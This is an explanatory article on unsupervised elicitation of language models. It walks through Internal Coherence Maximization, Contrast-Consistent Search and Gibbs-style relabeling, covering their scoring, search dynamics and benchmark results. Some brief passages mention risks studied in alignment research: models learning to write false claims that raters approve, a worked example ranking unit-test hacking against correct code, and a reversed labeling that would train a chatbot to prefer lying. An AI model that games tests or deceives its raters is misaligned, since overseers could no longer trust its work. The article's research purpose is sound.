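# Search dynamics and path dependence when an objective selects among labelings

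## What does it mean for an objective to choose the labels?

A label is the answer that goes with an example in a dataset, such as True or False for a claim, or "more helpful" for one of two chatbot replies. People usually supply the labels, and a language model learns the task from them. Some newer methods use no human labels. Instead, they use an objective, a formula that scores any possible set of labels based on a language model's own probabilities, and search for a set that scores well. The search begins with more or less arbitrary labels and changes a few at a time, partly at random. It can try only a small fraction of the possible sets, so two searches with the same data, model and objective may end with different labels. Models trained on those different labels may learn different concepts.

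### Why anyone would label without people

Human labels work where people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Where they can't, a model may copy its teachers' mistakes or learn to write false claims that people rate highly, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success (a mathematical proof, the code for an experiment), from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can fully specify the criteria. Problems arise on fuzzy tasks where people err systematically, such as working out what a body of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system. Hiring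 more annotators does not help much there, because errors in the same direction do not average out.

Even specialists disagree on questions of this kind. For *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers judge which proposal was better, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They estimated agreement at only 77%, even after filtering for strongly confident judgements. On another task, a language model did better than the people who would ordinarily have taught it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model reached about 80% when given the benchmark's reference labels, known as golden labels.

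Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model to apply a concept it already has, without giving it any correct labels. The idea goes back to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). CCS uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a sentence) that yields a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights solely to make its answers to contradictory statements confident and opposite. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM; Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses no probe and searches directly over the labels.

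### How a language model can score a set of labels

ICM uses a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). One can ask it a question by writing text that the answer would naturally complete. For example, Wen and colleagues end their prompts with "I think this Claim is" and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". In few-shot prompting, several labeled examples precede the question, and the model infers the task from them.

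Those labels need not be correct or come from a person. Suppose someone labels a hundred arithmetic solutions, hides one label, and asks the model to predict it from the other ninety-nine. If the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, such as True for correct arithmetic, the hidden label is easy to predict. If the labels are random, the model gives True and False about equal probability. Predictability therefore measures how well the labels fit a pattern the model recognizes, and it can be computed without an answer key.

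Call one complete assignment of a label to every example in the dataset a *labeling*. Two scores for labelings recur in this literature. With xᵢ for an example and yᵢ for its label, **mutual predictability** is the sum over all examples of

log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples),

so each label is predicted from every other one. **Coherence** predicts the labels one after another, each from those before it:

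log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x₃, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) + …

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A label that the model predicts with probability 0.9 adds −0.11 to the total, one predicted with probability 0.5 adds −0.69, and the highest possible total is zero. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, base their theory on coherence. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, use nearly the same quantity but average it over different orderings of the examples, because the right answers should not depend on the order.

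A labeling that gives every example the same label does well on both scores, because a model that has seen a long run of examples labeled True will confidently predict True for the next one, whatever its content. Such a labeling is called *degenerate* because it carries no information. To discourage it, Gadetsky and colleagues add a term to their objective that rewards variety among the answers. Wen and colleagues use *logical consistency*, simple rules that labels must obey together, such as that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True.

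The objective can rank any two labelings, but finding the best one is harder because there are so many. N yes-or-no examples allow 2ᴺ labelings, which is 16 for four examples and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128. For the 2,560 training examples that Wen and colleagues took from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the count has 771 digits. Consistency rules reduce the count but still leave too many labelings to check one by one. If the 2,560 statements formed 1,280 pairs of opposites, and exactly one statement in each pair had to be True, the count would still have 386 digits.

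By comparison, Wen and colleagues report that ICM takes two to four steps per label when it labels 128 examples, so at most about 500 steps, with a handful of candidates considered at each. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, notes that each step requires running the model once for every example already labeled, so the total compute grows with the square of the dataset size. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end chips. They got better results with *bootstrapping*, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labeled examples in the next round's prompts. Bootstrapping takes much less compute, but it also tries only a few labelings.

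### Four statements about harmlessness

The appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper gives an example small enough to search completely. It has two pairs of opposite statements. Statement x₁ is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and x₂ is the reverse. Statement x₃ is that hacking unit tests (making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job) is more harmless than writing correct code, and x₄ is the reverse.

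Labeling each of x₁ to x₄ True (T) or False (F) gives sixteen possible labelings. Wen and colleagues require x₁ and x₂ to have different labels, and likewise x₃ and x₄, which leaves four: FTFT, TFTF, FTTF and TFFT. The rule that two opposite rankings cannot both be True would by itself also allow both to be False, a tie, but the example excludes ties.

FTFT should score highest. Under FTFT, honesty is more harmless than lying and correct code is more harmless than cheating. This matches what a model trained on a lot of human text will take "harmless" to mean, and either judgement makes the other easy to predict. FTTF and TFFT each get one comparison right and one backwards, so each judgement makes the other look like a mistake. TFTF gets both comparisons backwards, but consistently, as if "more harmless" meant "more harmful". A reader who saw lying ranked as more harmless might well guess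 that cheating would be too.

In this invented example, each mirrored pair counts as a single choice, and the model gives the four labelings probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. The labelings in which correct code ranks as more harmless have a total probability of 0.65. The one in which honesty also ranks as more harmless has a probability of 0.60, so the model predicts the honesty label from the code label with probability 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. The other entries are calculated the same way.

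| Labeling | Ranked as more harmless | Assumed probability | Mutual predictability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTFT | honesty, correct code | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| TFTF | lying, hacking tests | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.20 |
| FTTF | honesty, hacking tests | 0.05 | −4.51 | −3.00 |
| TFFT | lying, correct code | 0.05 | −4.51 | −3.00 |

Both scores rank FTFT highest, but mutual predictability separates it from its exact reversal by only 0.15, compared with 0.69 for coherence. This is because mutual predictability measures how well each label fits the others, and the reversed labels also fit one another fairly well. Coherence also scores the model's prediction of the first label, made without seeing any other labels.

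A simple search over the table checks one pair at a time, flips that pair if doing so raises mutual predictability, and stops when no flip helps. If it starts at TFTF, it never moves, because flipping either pair drops the score from −0.31 to −4.51. TFTF is a *local optimum*, a labeling that no single allowed change improves, although a better one exists two flips away.

A search that starts at FTTF can improve by flipping either pair, and the pair it checks first determines where it ends. It reaches FTFT if it checks the code pair first and TFTF if it checks the honesty pair first. The second path reverses the one judgement that was right. The *basin* of an optimum is the set of starting points from which the search ends there. The basin of TFTF consists of TFTF and FTTF if the search always checks the honesty pair first, and of TFTF and TFFT if it always checks the code pair first.

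In practice, a *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes both the starting labels and the order of updates. If all four starts and both orders are equally likely, half of all seeds lead to the reversed labeling, even though the other labeling scores clearly better on the objective. This is *path dependence*, which means that the final labeling depends on the seed, the starting labels or the order of updates even when the data, model and objective are held fixed.

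A search can escape from TFTF only if it sometimes accepts a worse score, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often it does. Under the usual rule, a search at temperature 1 accepts a drop of 4.2 about 1.5% of the time, and a cooler search accepts it less often. A *Gibbs update* instead redraws one label from the model's probabilities given all the other current labels. At TFTF it would flip the honesty pair about one time in seven.

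### Why two runs can differ

When two runs on a real dataset return different labelings, the search may have failed to find the best one. A clear difference in score is a sign of this, and the remedy is to search more or search better, for example with several restarts, slower cooling, or a better starting point. Burns and colleagues train each CCS probe ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which requires no correct labels. Wen and colleagues found that starting with a random label on every example often trapped ICM, so they usually begin with about eight labeled examples and add the rest gradually.

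More searching doesn't help if the objective has several optima of nearly equal height. For example, politicians' statements might divide about as neatly by party as by truth, so two runs could each find a high-scoring labeling and still disagree on half the dataset. The relevant property is a concept's *salience*, meaning how readily the model takes it to be the one that a set of labels expresses. Somebody has to add information that distinguishes the candidate labelings, perhaps a further consistency rule, a sharper task description or a few examples with known answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of their work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and that people must still describe the task.

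The two runs may also agree about everything except the names. FTFT and TFTF differ on all four labels, yet both put x₁ and x₃ in one group and x₂ and x₄ in the other. CCS always has this ambiguity because its training loss does not specify which side of the probe means "Yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues try both namings and report the better accuracy, which requires golden labels. ICM has more to go on because the words "True" and "more harmless" already mean something to the model, though in the invented numbers above those meanings made a difference of only 0.15. The remedy is to compare groupings before labels, then settle the names with outside evidence. Swapped names are easy to spot because the two runs will disagree almost everywhere, whereas unrelated labelings with equal numbers of True and False agree about half the time. The swap matters because a chatbot trained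 on the reversed labels would learn to prefer lying.

These causes can occur together. A run stuck at TFTF has both stopped short of the best score and swapped the names.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the labels are right. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues found that without the consistency rule, ICM almost always gave every example the same label. Such runs are highly repeatable, but their labels are worthless. Logical consistency doesn't guarantee correct labels either. The annotators who judged the blog posts never contradicted themselves, yet they were wrong 40% of the time. Golden labels expose these failures on a benchmark, but as Canavan and colleagues observe, real tasks beyond human ability have no such labels. On those tasks, a wrong labeling that every seed reproduces would look just like a correct one.

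## How does Internal Coherence Maximization score and search labelings?

ICM has two parts, a score for sets of labels and a search for a set that scores well. Wen and colleagues published both in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They modeled the search on simulated annealing, an optimization method that proposes random changes and accepts fewer of those that lower the score as a setting called the temperature falls. ICM does not choose its changes at random, so a run that reaches the reversed labeling TFTF from the harmlessness example stays there at any temperature.

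### The score

For a set D of labeled examples, the score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, I(D) counts logical inconsistencies, and α sets how much predictability weighs against them.

Qiu and colleagues call ICM's objective the bidirectional variant of coherence, because the model predicts each label from the labels both before and after it. Changing one label can therefore alter every term in P(D), so ICM has to recompute them all. They say the one-directional form makes both large-scale optimization and formal analysis possible.

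ICM computes I(D) by applying a function c, which returns 0 or 1, to every pair of examples and adding up the results. Wen and colleagues describe c as checking whether two labels are consistent, which suggests that 1 means consistent. But the score would then penalize consistency, so c has to be 1 for a contradiction. The paper also gives pseudocode for a variant of ICM that repairs a contradiction by choosing the label with the largest c, which makes sense only if 1 means consistent. Anyone who implements both algorithms from the paper therefore has to reverse c in one of them.

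Under the rules behind c, two solutions to a math problem that reach different answers cannot both be True, and neither can two opposite rankings. For TruthfulQA, the paper's rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be True, but Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM used a stricter rule built from the golden labels. That rule requires answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels match and opposite labels if they don't.

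One example is the question of which is the biggest European city that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the search must label all four True or all four False. If the model is confident that one is wrong, the rule requires the other three to be labeled False too. The search therefore uses the golden labels to group the answers, though not to determine which group is True. Finding these groups is a large part of what an unsupervised method should have to do without labels.

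At the usual α of 50, the penalty for a contradiction is small. I(D) counts each pair in both orders, so one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, while increasing a single label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it by 29. A set with several contradictions can easily outscore a set with none. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate repair step.

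### One iteration

A run begins by picking eight examples at random and giving them random labels. With none, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing. After repairing any contradictions among the eight, ICM repeats these steps:

1. Lower the temperature T according to a fixed formula.
2. Sample an example, which may or may not have a label already.
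3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labeled examples.
4. Repair any contradictions.
5. Compute Δ, the new score minus the old one. Keep the new labels if Δ is positive. Otherwise keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), and go back to the old ones if that fails.

Step 2 gives an unlabeled example about 100 times the usual sampling weight if it shares a consistency rule with a labeled one. Suppose there are 128 comparisons in 64 mirrored pairs, with eight labeled examples from eight different pairs. Their eight mirror images have a combined weight of 800, and the other 120 examples have a combined weight of 120, so the next example is a mirror image 87% of the time, compared with 6% under even sampling. The search therefore tends to finish one group of related examples before starting another.

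The repair step looks for a contradictory pair, lists the consistent ways to label the two examples, and picks the one with the highest U. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues illustrate this step with simple sums. The current labels mark "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as True, and the search then samples "5 + 5 = 10", which the model also labels True. The table shows this case with invented probabilities, listed in the order of the statements.

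| 5 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Assumed probabilities | P(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | not yet labeled | 0.05, 0.60 | −3.51 | −175 |
| True | True | True | 0.05, 0.70, 0.60 | −3.86 | −195 |
| True | True | False | 0.05, 0.50, 0.10 | −5.99 | −300 |
| False | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | −8 |
| False | True | False | 0.90, 0.60, 0.05 | −3.61 | −181 |

Without the repair, adding the new label would lower the score from −175 to −195. By the tenth iteration, the search would accept such a drop less than 0.2% of the time, so it would usually reject a correct label because an older one was wrong. The repair reaches the fourth row instead by adding the new label and reversing the old one in a single move. This raises the score by about 168 points, so the search always accepts it.

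The repair takes effect only if it raises U, so it does not always succeed. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.8 for each of two incompatible answers. Relabeling one of them False lowers U by 69 points, and removing the contradiction adds back 2. Even if the other answer's label then became certain, U would rise by only 11 more. The contradiction therefore stays unless the change also makes the remaining labels easier to predict.

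The temperature at iteration n is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n))

With the natural logarithm, T is 10 at the first iteration, 5.9 at the second, 3.0 at the tenth, 1.8 at the hundredth and 1.4 at the five-hundredth, so most of the cooling happens in the first ten iterations. The floor of 0.01 has no effect in practice, because T would take about 10⁴³⁸ iterations to reach it. Wen and colleagues call 0.99 the cooling rate, which could mislead readers used to the common schedule that multiplies the temperature by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.99, that schedule would reach the floor in about 690 steps.

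The effective temperatures are lower than these values because α multiplies the log probabilities before the search compares them with T. At ICM's starting temperature of T = 10, with α = 50, the search accepts a drop in mutual predictability with the same probability as it would at T = 0.2 without α. The chance of accepting the drop of 4.2 that leads out of TFTF is then less than one in a billion.

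Wen and colleagues always start with α at 50. They report that a large α usually gives better labels but can make the search reject new labels too often, so they sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. They choose the value based on how fast the search runs on the training data, without validation labels, so the method stays unsupervised. A person still adjusts a setting that affects which labels the search accepts, however.

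The pseudocode uses N for both the number of examples and the number of iterations, which would allow at most one iteration per example, but actual runs took more. When labeling 128 examples, Wen and colleagues needed an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems for which the model judges proposed solutions. The June version calls these "forward passes", meaning single runs of the model. The revised paper calls them "iterations", which must be correct because one iteration takes many forward passes.

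### What it takes to admit a new example

Each newly labeled example adds a zero or negative term to the sum in P(D). It can raise the score only if it makes the existing labels easier to predict by enough to outweigh that term.

If adding a new label doesn't change the probabilities of the existing ones, then with α at 50 it lowers the score by 0.5 points when the model predicts it with probability 0.99, by 5.3 at 0.9, and by 17.8 at 0.7. At the hundredth iteration, the search would accept these labels 76% of the time, 5% of the time, and about once in 20,000 tries, respectively. Lowering α to 20 would raise the chance for the label at 0.9 from 5% to 31%, which is why a smaller α speeds up a stalled search. If the new example instead made 100 existing labels each about 0.1% more probable, the gain would offset the loss from a new label at 0.9.

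The search tends to add easy examples first and leave uncertain ones for later. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that this ordering contributed to ICM's accuracy. To test this, they changed bootstrapping so that each round passed on only the model's most confident predictions. With one round of bootstrapping, the change helped on TruthfulQA and made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. With more rounds, it did not do much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

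Because the score is a sum, it is also hard to compare between sets of different sizes, such as one run that has labeled 100 examples and another that has labeled 120. An empty set scores zero, and no labeled set can score higher, but the search does not collapse to the empty set because it never removes a label.

All this assumes that ICM adds the log probabilities, as in the formula in both versions of the paper. If the code averaged them instead, a new label would raise the average whenever it was more predictable than the existing labels were on average, and a less predictable label would lower it only slightly. Suppose 99 labels have an average log probability of −0.2 and the search tries to add one with probability 0.5. The average falls by 0.005, which lowers the score by a quarter of a point, and at the hundredth iteration the search accepts the label 87% of the time. With a sum,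 the chance is about four in a billion. Averaging would also make contradictions matter more, since the penalty would stay at 2 points while the predictability term shrank.

Judging by published results, working code may depart from the formula. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label survey questions as people in a given country would answer them. They kept α at 50 and used the same temperature constants. They report coherence scores between 99 and 150 for Britain, Indonesia and Nigeria, where higher is better. A sum or average of log probabilities cannot be positive, but an average of log odds (the log probability of the chosen label minus that of the alternative) can be. Multiplied by 50, that average would give scores in this range if the chosen labels were typically 7 to 20 times as probable as the alternatives.

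Other formulas would also fit, and Mahbub and colleagues may have changed the score for their own purposes. The papers don't establish what Wen and colleagues' released code computes. This matters when comparing runs, because two groups can both use ICM with α = 50 and still apply very different tests to each new label.

### Where ICM leaves simulated annealing behind

Textbook simulated annealing starts with a complete solution and proposes random changes to it. Proofs that it eventually finds the best solution assume that a series of these changes can turn any solution into any other and that the cooling is slow enough.

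ICM always proposes the model's most probable label for the example it samples. If a labeling has no contradictions and every example already has its most probable label given the others, the search stays there at any temperature, because every proposal matches the existing label. TFTF is such a labeling. Given a label that ranks hacking unit tests as more harmless than writing correct code, the model predicts the label that ranks lying as more harmless than honesty. ICM therefore never proposes the flip that could lead out of TFTF, though a Gibbs update sometimes would.

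Such a labeling need not even be a local optimum of ICM's own score. Suppose the model gives an example's current label a probability of 0.55. Flipping the label would lower that example's term by 0.20. If the flip also raised the probabilities of ten other labels from 0.80 to 0.85, their terms would rise by 0.61 in total, and the score would improve. ICM doesn't try the flip because it chooses each label using only that example's term, and computes the whole sum only to decide whether to accept the choice.

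The temperature matters when a newly proposed label improves its own term but makes the others worse, and when adding a new example lowers the total score. In ICM, the temperature therefore mainly controls which examples join the labeled set and when. It does much less to help the search explore different labels for examples already in the set.

The growing set of labels makes up for some of this. The label that was most probable given ten examples may not be the most probable given fifty, and the search can correct it the next time it samples that example. ICM's objective changes each time it adds an example, whereas an annealer that works on a complete labeling maximizes the same objective throughout. Early labels influence the model's predictions for later examples, and the labels those examples receive become part of the evidence for keeping the early ones.

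The search can also escape through the repair step, which can reverse an old label while adding a new one, as it did with "5 + 5 = 8". But this step acts only on contradictions, so it can't fix labels that are wrong but consistent with one another, as in TFTF.

### A variant that uses fine-tuning

The original algorithm needs all the labeled examples to fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues could fit only about 160 of the 2,048 Alpaca training examples into a prompt, so the labels for the full set must have come from several smaller searches or from prompts that held only some of the other labels. Conversations used to train commercial chatbots can be thousands of tokens long, and far fewer of them would fit.

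For such data, the revised paper gives a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights). The variant first has the model label every example with no labeled examples in the prompt. Then, within each group of logically related examples, it keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to be consistent with it.

Next, the variant splits the data at random into several parts, called folds, keeping related examples together. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. After making the new labels consistent, it merges the folds, trains the model on the whole set, and starts another round with a new split.

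Computing mutual predictability exactly by fine-tuning would take one model per example, or 5,000 models for 5,000 examples. With ten folds, each round takes ten models, plus one more trained on the merged labels. The resulting measure is cruder because the model that relabels an example is trained without the labels for the rest of that example's fold as well.

The variant never computes U and has no temperature or acceptance step. Each round replaces the old labels with the new ones, whether or not the new labels are more predictable as a set. This is more like bootstrapping than annealing. The random splits and the training still introduce chance, but there is no cooling schedule to affect the result.

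The variant also has a surprising starting point. It begins with the model's own unprompted labels for every example, and Wen and colleagues report that the prompting version often got trapped when it began that way. The variant's pseudocode may also hold labels in place. After the first round, each round's copies start from a model trained on the merged labels for the whole dataset. Each copy has therefore learned the old labels of the fold it is about to relabel, which makes it more likely to repeat them. Starting each copy from the original model would avoid this.

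Wen and colleagues used the variant to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the base model behind Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on the labels and used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The reward model did somewhat worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

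### Accuracy on the benchmarks

For the smaller experiments, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned or prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with ICM's labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the rest. The accuracies below are for the resulting models on test examples. The GPT-4o column gives the accuracy after training on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o instead, with each label decided by a majority vote of ten answers.

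| Task | ICM | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 (golden) | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 (golden) | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 (human) | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 (golden) | 77.0 ± 0.0 | not reported |

ICM comes within about a percentage point of golden labels on the three tasks that have them. On Alpaca it does better than human labels, but each human label came from a single annotator, while each test label is the majority vote of four. If anything, the comparison with CCS favors CCS, because Wen and colleagues report results for its best layer and the better of the two ways to assign labels to its outputs. Without labeled examples or training, the Llama models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50%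 on Alpaca.

The TruthfulQA result is the least convincing of the four because its consistency rule uses golden labels. ICM's training sets had at most 2,560 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, the models trained on golden labels gained about ten points, while their own unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. They did not test ICM at that size, but much of the close match probably depends on keeping the training sets small, because a large set can teach a model something new rather than mostly drawing out what it already knows.

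ICM's labels help the model more than other labels of the same accuracy. When Wen and colleagues prompted the model with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random, it always did substantially worse. Mahbub and colleagues found the same on their survey questions, where ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points. On one of their two survey datasets, the less coherent labels did no better than giving the model no examples. This is probably because ICM's mistakes follow a pattern the model recognizes, which makes the labels easier to learn from but also means the model learns the mistakes.

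The small ± figures do not show that ICM finds the same labeling each time. Wen and colleagues report averages over three runs for the first three tasks, but results from training on golden labels, which involves no search, vary about as much. Even two models that are each 77% accurate on GSM8K could disagree on up to 46% of the test examples.

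## What do Gibbs-style updates do, and what does their convergence theorem promise?

ICM can never leave a labeling like TFTF, but a Gibbs update sometimes does, because it draws each label at random from the model's probabilities. In the harmlessness example, a long run of Gibbs updates would visit all four labelings many times. Two methods build on these updates. Gadetsky and colleagues redraw all the labels together in rounds. Qiu and colleagues redraw them one at a time and prove that the starting labels eventually stop mattering, though this can take billions of updates.

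### Relabeling a dataset in rounds

Gadetsky and colleagues score a labeling by drawing N examples in random order, dividing their coherence by N, and averaging over all such draws. With N = 1, this reduces to zero-shot prompting, where the model answers each question with no examples in the prompt. With a larger N, labelings score higher when their answers fit together.

They have two ways of searching for high-scoring answers. One fine-tunes the model to produce them. The other, unsupervised in-context learning, only needs prompts, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private:

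1. Ask the model every question zero-shot.
2. For each question, put a random sample of the other questions in the prompt with their current answers, and draw a new answer.
3. Do this five times per question with different samples, and keep the majority answer.
4. Once every question has a new answer, replace all the old answers and begin the next round.

A run usually has five rounds. Gadetsky and colleagues point out the resemblance to Gibbs sampling, but it is loose, because a Gibbs update conditions on all the other current labels and each prompt here holds only a sample of them. The majority vote also favors the more probable answer more strongly than a single draw would. If the model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 on each draw, that answer wins a five-draw vote 84% of the time, about the same as if the temperature were halved.

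To avoid biased predictions, they choose the examples in each prompt so that every answer appears about equally often. This also works against degenerate labelings. It suits their benchmarks well because they had already balanced the datasets using the true labels. On a real dataset where 95% of claims were false, prompts with equal numbers of True and False would mislead the model.

The table gives percent accuracy on new test questions. The last two columns show results for prompts that include labeled examples, with labels from the model itself or from the benchmark.

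| Model and task | Zero-shot | Model's own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 13 language tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, subjective or objective sentences | 42.9 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GSM8K | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, positive or negative film reviews | 68.6 | 54.3 | 61.0 |

On average, the model's own labels close most of the gap between having no examples and having correct ones. The method fails in the last row, where even correct examples made the smallest Llama model worse at judging film reviews, and its own labels made it worse still. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their framework helps only models that can learn from examples in a prompt.

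Telling subjective from objective sentences is a task with two equally common answers, so the zero-shot accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing. Relabeling still reached 74.2%, so a run can recover from a poor start. But accuracy came close to its best after only a few rounds, and every run began from zero-shot answers, so the results don't show where a run with other starting labels would end. The table they come from also doesn't report the spread between runs.

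### What coherence assumes about order

Qiu and colleagues optimize coherence, the log-probability of a labeling when each label is predicted from the ones before it. The logarithm is base 2, so coherence is in bits. A labeling with a coherence of −3 bits has a probability of one in eight.

A dataset has no natural order, so coherence is well defined only if the order makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues assume this in the form of a chain rule. For two labels, it requires

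P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) = P(y₂) · P(y₁ | y₂)

Any probability distribution over the two labels satisfies this equation. A language model's prompted predictions satisfy it only approximately, because the model reads its examples from first to last, and its predictions for one order need not match those for the other.

Suppose the model gives True and False equal probability for whichever of two statements, A and B, comes first. If A comes first, the model gives B the same label as A with probability 0.9. If B comes first, it gives A the same label as B with probability 0.6. Labeling both statements True then has a coherence of −1.15 bits when A comes first and −1.74 bits when B comes first.

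Qiu and colleagues defend the assumption as a first approximation. They argue that in-context learning behaves somewhat like Bayesian inference, where the order of the evidence doesn't matter, and that their prompts mix different kinds of examples, so the topic doesn't change sharply partway through. They leave open how large the error can be.

### Burgers, fries and the two objectives

Their main worked example has two questions: which sauce to put on burgers and which to dip fries in. The model's joint probabilities for the answers are as follows, where ε is small.

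| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.3 | ε | ε |
| **Fries: ketchup** | ε | 0.175 − ε | 0.175 − ε |
| **Fries: other** | ε | 0.175 − ε | 0.175 − ε |

When ε = 0, mayo is the least probable answer to either question alone, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayo on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 bits, compared with −2.51 bits for mustard with ketchup.

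Mutual predictability separates the pairs further. If one answer is mayo, the other is certain to be mayo, so the mayo pair scores 0 bits, the highest possible. If the fries get ketchup, the burger gets mustard with probability one half, and vice versa, so that pair scores −2 bits.

Mutual predictability widens the gap between the two best labelings here, whereas it narrowed the gap in the harmlessness example. For two labels, it equals coherence plus pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable the labels are together than they would be if they were unrelated. Mutual predictability therefore favors labels that imply each other, even if the model assigns the combination a low probability. Suppose the mayo pair had a probability of only 0.02 and the four pairs without mayo had 0.245 each. Mutual predictability would still be 0 bits for the mayo pair and −2 for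 the others, but coherence would reverse the ranking, with −5.64 bits for the mayo pair and −2.03 for the others. A search for mutual predictability can thus settle on an odd concept whose labels imply each other, even though the model gives it about a twelfth of the probability of each alternative.

Statisticians have long used the product of such conditional probabilities. *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) traces it to Julian Besag, who in 1975 proposed this pseudo-likelihood as a substitute for joint probabilities that were too hard to compute. With language models, the joint probability is easier to compute than the product, because one pass over a prompt gives every term of the coherence, while mutual predictability needs a separate pass for each label. Besag's method also adjusts a model to fit fixed data, whereas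 ICM keeps the model fixed and adjusts the labels. Good results from using the product to fit models are therefore weak evidence that it works for choosing labels.

Qiu and colleagues expect the two objectives to pick similar labelings when there are many examples. Most labels then have plenty of examples before them, and adding the later ones barely changes the prediction. This makes the two totals similar, but different labelings can still score highest. If a labeling and its reversal both fit together well, nearly all of the difference in their coherence comes from the terms for the first few labels, which mutual predictability doesn't include. The model has little but the ordinary meaning of the words to go on when it predicts those labels.

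### What the theorem promises

The search starts from any complete labeling and applies a Gibbs update to one randomly chosen example at a time. The update raises the model's probability for each label to the power β, the inverse temperature, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a new label from them. At β = 1, it draws from the model's own probabilities. When β is large, it almost always picks the most probable label.

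Qiu and colleagues prove that if one stops a very long run at a random moment, the chance of finding any given labeling is proportional to 2^(β × its coherence), regardless of the starting labels. They present this as the standard result for Gibbs sampling and don't claim it is new.

The proof shows that moves between any two labelings balance out. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the target probability of the mayo pair is 0.3. An update picks the burger question half the time, so it changes the pair's burger answer to mustard with probability ½ × 0.001/0.302. The product of these two probabilities is about 0.0005. In the other direction, mustard on the burger with mayo on the fries has a target probability of 0.001, and an update changes the mustard to mayo with probability ½ × 0.3/0.302. The product is again about 0.0005. If every such pair of moves balances, a sampler that has reached the target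 distribution stays in it.

The theorem also requires that every labeling be reachable from every other by changing one label at a time, with each change having nonzero probability. Language models meet this condition almost automatically, because they assign at least a tiny probability to every possible answer.

The theorem is about the distribution of labelings, so two fully converged runs can still return different labelings. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 labels with probability 0.9, regardless of the other labels. Two converged runs will then disagree on 18 labels on average at β = 1, and will almost never disagree at β = 4.

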